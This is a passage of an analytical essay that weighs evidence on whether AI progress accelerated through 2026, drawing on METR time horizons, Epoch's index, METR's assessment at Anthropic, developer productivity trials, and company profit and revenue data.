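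METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its long-run figure still relies on the old tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the time horizon is good evidence against a slowdown but only moderate evidence of an acceleration. It agrees with Epoch's index. Five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year is one doubling every 130 days. The two measures agree partly because Epoch found the five-point rule by comparing them.

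Progress could still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised figures, argues that the fast pace is temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of developers' computing budgets, so they could increase the computing power they used for it much faster than the budgets themselves grew. Once it takes up a large share, they can't. The essay predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. GPT-6 Astra's score shows no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026.

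Some of the acceleration also came from spending more computation on each answer, which is why Gundlach and colleagues found slower gains at a constant cost. Epoch lists this extra computation among several changes that arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, and can't separate their effects.

### Inside Anthropic

The most recent evidence is METR's report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computation and on how the company's employees used AI. They also held about 15 interviews.

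METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, written by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, explains that this version follows Epoch's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. According to extracts published by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

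Overall, METR thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and stressed how uncertain that share was. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

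Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Mowshowitz notes in METR's favour that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

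The baseline may also have been unusually low. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been slow for special reasons, and Epoch's public scores give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, which matches an estimate Anthropic published before METR's report. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind the leader and ended it slightly ahead. The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, a ratio of only 1.2.

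So Anthropic was partly catching up, and the public scores are weak evidence that the whole field sped up again in late 2025. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make this hard to believe. Newcomers can't use those models, so they couldn't have noticed this part of the acceleration even with close attention.

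### Slower outside code and mathematics?

A general slowdown doesn't fit any of these measures. An uneven slowdown is harder to rule out, because the measures that show an acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch acknowledges this and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR likewise limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

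WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, so it may look like the missing evidence that progress slowed. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits.

But WeirdML is a programming test, and a computer marks the answers. If progress depended only on whether a computer can check the work, it should have sped up on WeirdML too. The result suggests that progress depends instead on whether developers train for that kind of work, and they might well not train for many everyday uses of AI. The evidence is thin, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change of pace. The result also doesn't show a slowdown, since a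 newcomer whose tasks resembled WeirdML would have seen models improve as fast in 2026 as in 2024.

Other comparisons between fields are mixed. In 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine benchmarks in different areas. The horizon for operating a computer by sight was far shorter than for programming, but it was growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving cars was growing much more slowly, at well under one doubling a year. Someone who judges AI by self-driving cars has therefore seen slower progress than a programmer has.

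For ordinary conversation, the best evidence is still blind tests such as Surge AI's, in which GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. An uneven slowdown would explain that result, but so would GPT-4o already being good enough, or GPT-5 being less flattering. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a test of advice or letter-writing that was hard enough that GPT-4 did badly and that people had scored the same way every year since 2023, but no such test seems to exist.

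An uneven slowdown is therefore possible but unproven. There is good evidence that progress was uneven, as Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor had predicted, but much less that it slowed after 2024 for any common use of the models.

### Benchmark tasks and real ones

A related objection is that benchmarks exaggerate progress even in programming, because real work is messier. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes this case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), using figures from inside two AI companies. OpenAI published data on how often its models succeed at its own staff's tasks, by task length, and Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon.

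Naam concludes that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company reported because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He then used the models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate how long a task they should manage on METR's scale. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the lengths he found. The original *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, gave a figure more than 100 times too high.

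Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person new to the project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect how long their own specialists would take, the unexplained gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. A gap of that size still matters to someone deciding what to hand over to a model, and it fits METR's finding that software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass an automatic test.

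However, this gap in ability doesn't by itself show how fast ability is improving. If the real tasks AI can complete were always 33 times shorter than those it can complete on METR's benchmark, their length would still double just as often. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, AI would reach any given task length in real work about 22 months after reaching it on the benchmark.

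Naam recognises this, and argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend had implied. This is the most direct evidence so far that progress on real work is slower than on benchmarks. But it covers less than half a year at one company, and Naam compares it with forecasts, not with an earlier pace on the same kind of work. The tasks could also have changed, because people tend to give a better model vaguer and harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate even while it improved.

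Some evidence also points in the other direction. METR's summary of its Anthropic report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists reasons its estimate could be too low. One is that growth on Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### Do better models make people faster?

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected real work. It recruited 16 programmers who had spent years on large open-source projects and had them list tasks they would have done anyway. It then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

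The programmers didn't notice. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, an article about the trial. Critics of AI often cite the result as evidence that its benefits are imaginary. If experienced professionals can misjudge AI's effect on their own working day by this much, newcomers' impressions of how fast the whole field is moving also deserve little confidence, whether they think progress is fast or slow.

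METR's own time-horizon estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that slows people down. To investigate the discrepancy, METR had the model attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects by itself. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use because the documentation, test coverage or code quality fell short. The models could do much of the work, but people still had to check and repair it.

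A single trial can't show whether progress has slowed, so the follow-up matters more for that question. In February 2026, METR published data from a second experiment, which used the tools of late 2025. Programmers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

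Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR suspected that the true benefit was larger, because many programmers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it, which are probably the ones where AI helps most. If the estimates are taken at face value, the returning programmers went from losing a fifth of their time with AI to saving almost a fifth of it in under a year. So the practical benefit seems to have grown in this group, but it was still well below what time horizons of several hours might suggest.

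### Profits and revenue

The slow effects of AI are clearest at the level of whole companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Over the same period, the best models improved at the fastest pace Epoch had measured. This is close to what Marcus told Newport in 2025, and to what Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor predicted, that adoption would be the bottleneck.

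In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever also said he was puzzled that models did very well on tests while their economic impact seemed to lag far behind. He suspected that developers had trained the models too closely on the kinds of problem in the tests, and that the models generalise much worse than people do. If he is right, the effects are slow partly because the models are less capable than their scores suggest, and better training would help. The explanation from Narayanan and his co-authors implies that companies would be slow to benefit even from an excellent model.

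The history of electricity favours the second view, or at least shows that such delays can happen. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how factory owners first used electric motors simply to replace the steam engine, which saved them little. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The technology had improved throughout those years, but the improvement was hard to see in most factories.

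McKinsey's figure counts companies that see any effect from AI, however small, so a company whose gain grew from 0.1% of profit to 5% would be in the 37% both times. The flat share shows that the benefits have not spread to more companies, but it doesn't show whether they have grown at the companies that already had them.

AI companies' revenue suggests that some customers are getting much more out of AI than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. Customers don't usually increase their spending this much on something they don't find useful, although some of this spending will be on experiments they later drop.

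Even this acceleration comes partly from adding together the revenue of two companies that grow at different rates. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a fifth of the total and grows 10-fold every year, while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, though neither company has sped up. Spending moved towards Anthropic, whose products programmers and businesses were buying fastest.

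Under that pattern, most people would notice little change. A fast-growing group of customers, many of them in software, pays for far more AI than a year ago, while nearly two-thirds of companies see no effect on their profits. In Quinnipiac's polls, Americans reported about the same effect of AI on their daily lives in 2026 as in 2025. Newcomers who judge AI by its effects at work or at home may therefore be right that little has changed there, and mistaken only in concluding that the models have stopped improving.
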